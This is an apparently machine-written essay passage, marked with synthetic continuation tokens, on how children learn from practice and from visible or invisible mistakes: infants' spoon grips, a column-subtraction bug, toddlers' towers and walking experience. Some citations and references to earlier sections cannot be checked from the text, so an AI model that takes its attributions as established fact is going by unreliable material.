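Dixon and Kelley report something similar in arithmetic. Children aged 9 to 13 saw that 31 × 8 is 248 and had to work out 23 × 8. As they solved more of these pairs correctly, they came to understand that increasing either number increases the product. They had been able to multiply for years without understanding this.

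Practising a method that already works can therefore teach a child something new, much as PaLM's training seems to have improved its votes on questions it had not practised. But the method has to be right, because a player who traced the gears incorrectly would have been repeating a misleading pattern. Karmiloff-Smith also later proposed that children reorganise their knowledge after they become reliably successful. *Representational Redescription and the Development of Cognitive Flexibility* (1995) criticises many features of that theory but keeps its underlying idea that flexible thinking depends on how people represent what they know.

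### Mistakes without consequences

Keen and colleagues also studied how infants learn to hold a spoon. They offered each infant a loaded spoon with its handle pointing sometimes left and sometimes right. An infant who always uses the same hand will sometimes grip the spoon the wrong way round and put the handle in their mouth. At nine months, infants noticed the mistake only when no food arrived. At 14 months, they often corrected it on the way to their mouth, and by 19 months they usually looked at the handle first and chose the better hand.

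They made no such progress with rattles and other toys with handles, where a bad grip has no obvious consequence. The researchers then gave 19-month-olds a dipper of water to pour over a toy waterwheel. The water spilled if they used a bad grip. The children used the right grip 79% of the time with the dipper and 93% with the spoon.

This comes close to comparing visible and invisible failure in the same children, though the tasks differ in other ways. Spoons are more familiar than dippers, and infants seem to plan better when a tool will touch their own body. They gripped a hairbrush correctly more often when brushing their own hair than when brushing a toy lion. The visible consequence may have helped with the dipper, but it did not eliminate the difference between the two tools.

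A wrong answer in arithmetic looks just like a right one. Suppose a child subtracts 17 from 43 by taking the smaller digit from the larger in each column. In the units column, 7 − 3 = 4, and in the tens column, 4 − 1 = 3, so the child writes 34. The correct answer is 26, but the child sees no sign of the mistake, as they would if something fell or spilled.

The method is also right quite often. In two-digit problems where the upper number has the larger tens digit, it works whenever the lower units digit is no larger than the upper one, which is true of 55 of the 100 possible pairs of units digits. If the child's first exercises involve no borrowing, the method will give the right answer to all of them before it first fails. Like the rule that everything balances at its middle, it is a good generalisation from too narrow a set of cases.

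The child could find the error by adding 34 and 17, which makes 51, not 43. They would have to know that addition reverses subtraction, think of using it, and then decide whether the mistake is in the subtraction or the check. A child who trusts the original method may redo the addition instead. Without an answer key, a teacher or a habit of checking, they could keep subtracting this way indefinitely, perhaps growing more confident, as adults in the laboratory did when they repeated choices without seeing the results.

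### Growth, teaching and practice

The average height of the towers toddlers build doubles between 17 and 23 months of age. During those six months, the toddlers grow, adults show them how to build, and many of their towers fall. Observing the same children at both ages is not enough to determine how much each contributed.

Researchers can separate some of the causes by comparing children of the same age. *The Impact of Different Periods of Walking Experience on Kinematic Gait Parameters* reports that children take their first unsupported steps between about 8 and 18 months, so two toddlers of the same age can differ by months in walking experience. If the more experienced toddler walks better, age alone is not the reason. But that child may have started early because of stronger legs, better balance or more opportunity to practise.

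Comparisons between cultures have a similar problem. Macmillan's *Motor Development* reports that babies who go through exercise regimes develop motor skills earlier than North American babies, while Aché and Chinese infants develop them somewhat later. But families that exercise their babies change both the amount of practice and the help that goes with it. Some differences aren't due to learning, since the same infants walked more maturely naked than in nappies.

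Ossmy and colleagues point out that an ideal experiment would let one baby learn to walk under one set of conditions, then start over under another. They used a simulated robot because nobody can do this with a child.

Changes within a single session are the strongest evidence that children correct themselves, because growth cannot explain a change that takes half an hour. Karmiloff-Smith and Inhelder saw children go through part of the sequence in a single session, when other children had taken months or years. But the experimenters chose which block to offer next based on what they thought the child believed. Choosing a block well can be a way of teaching, even if the adult never says whether the child is right.
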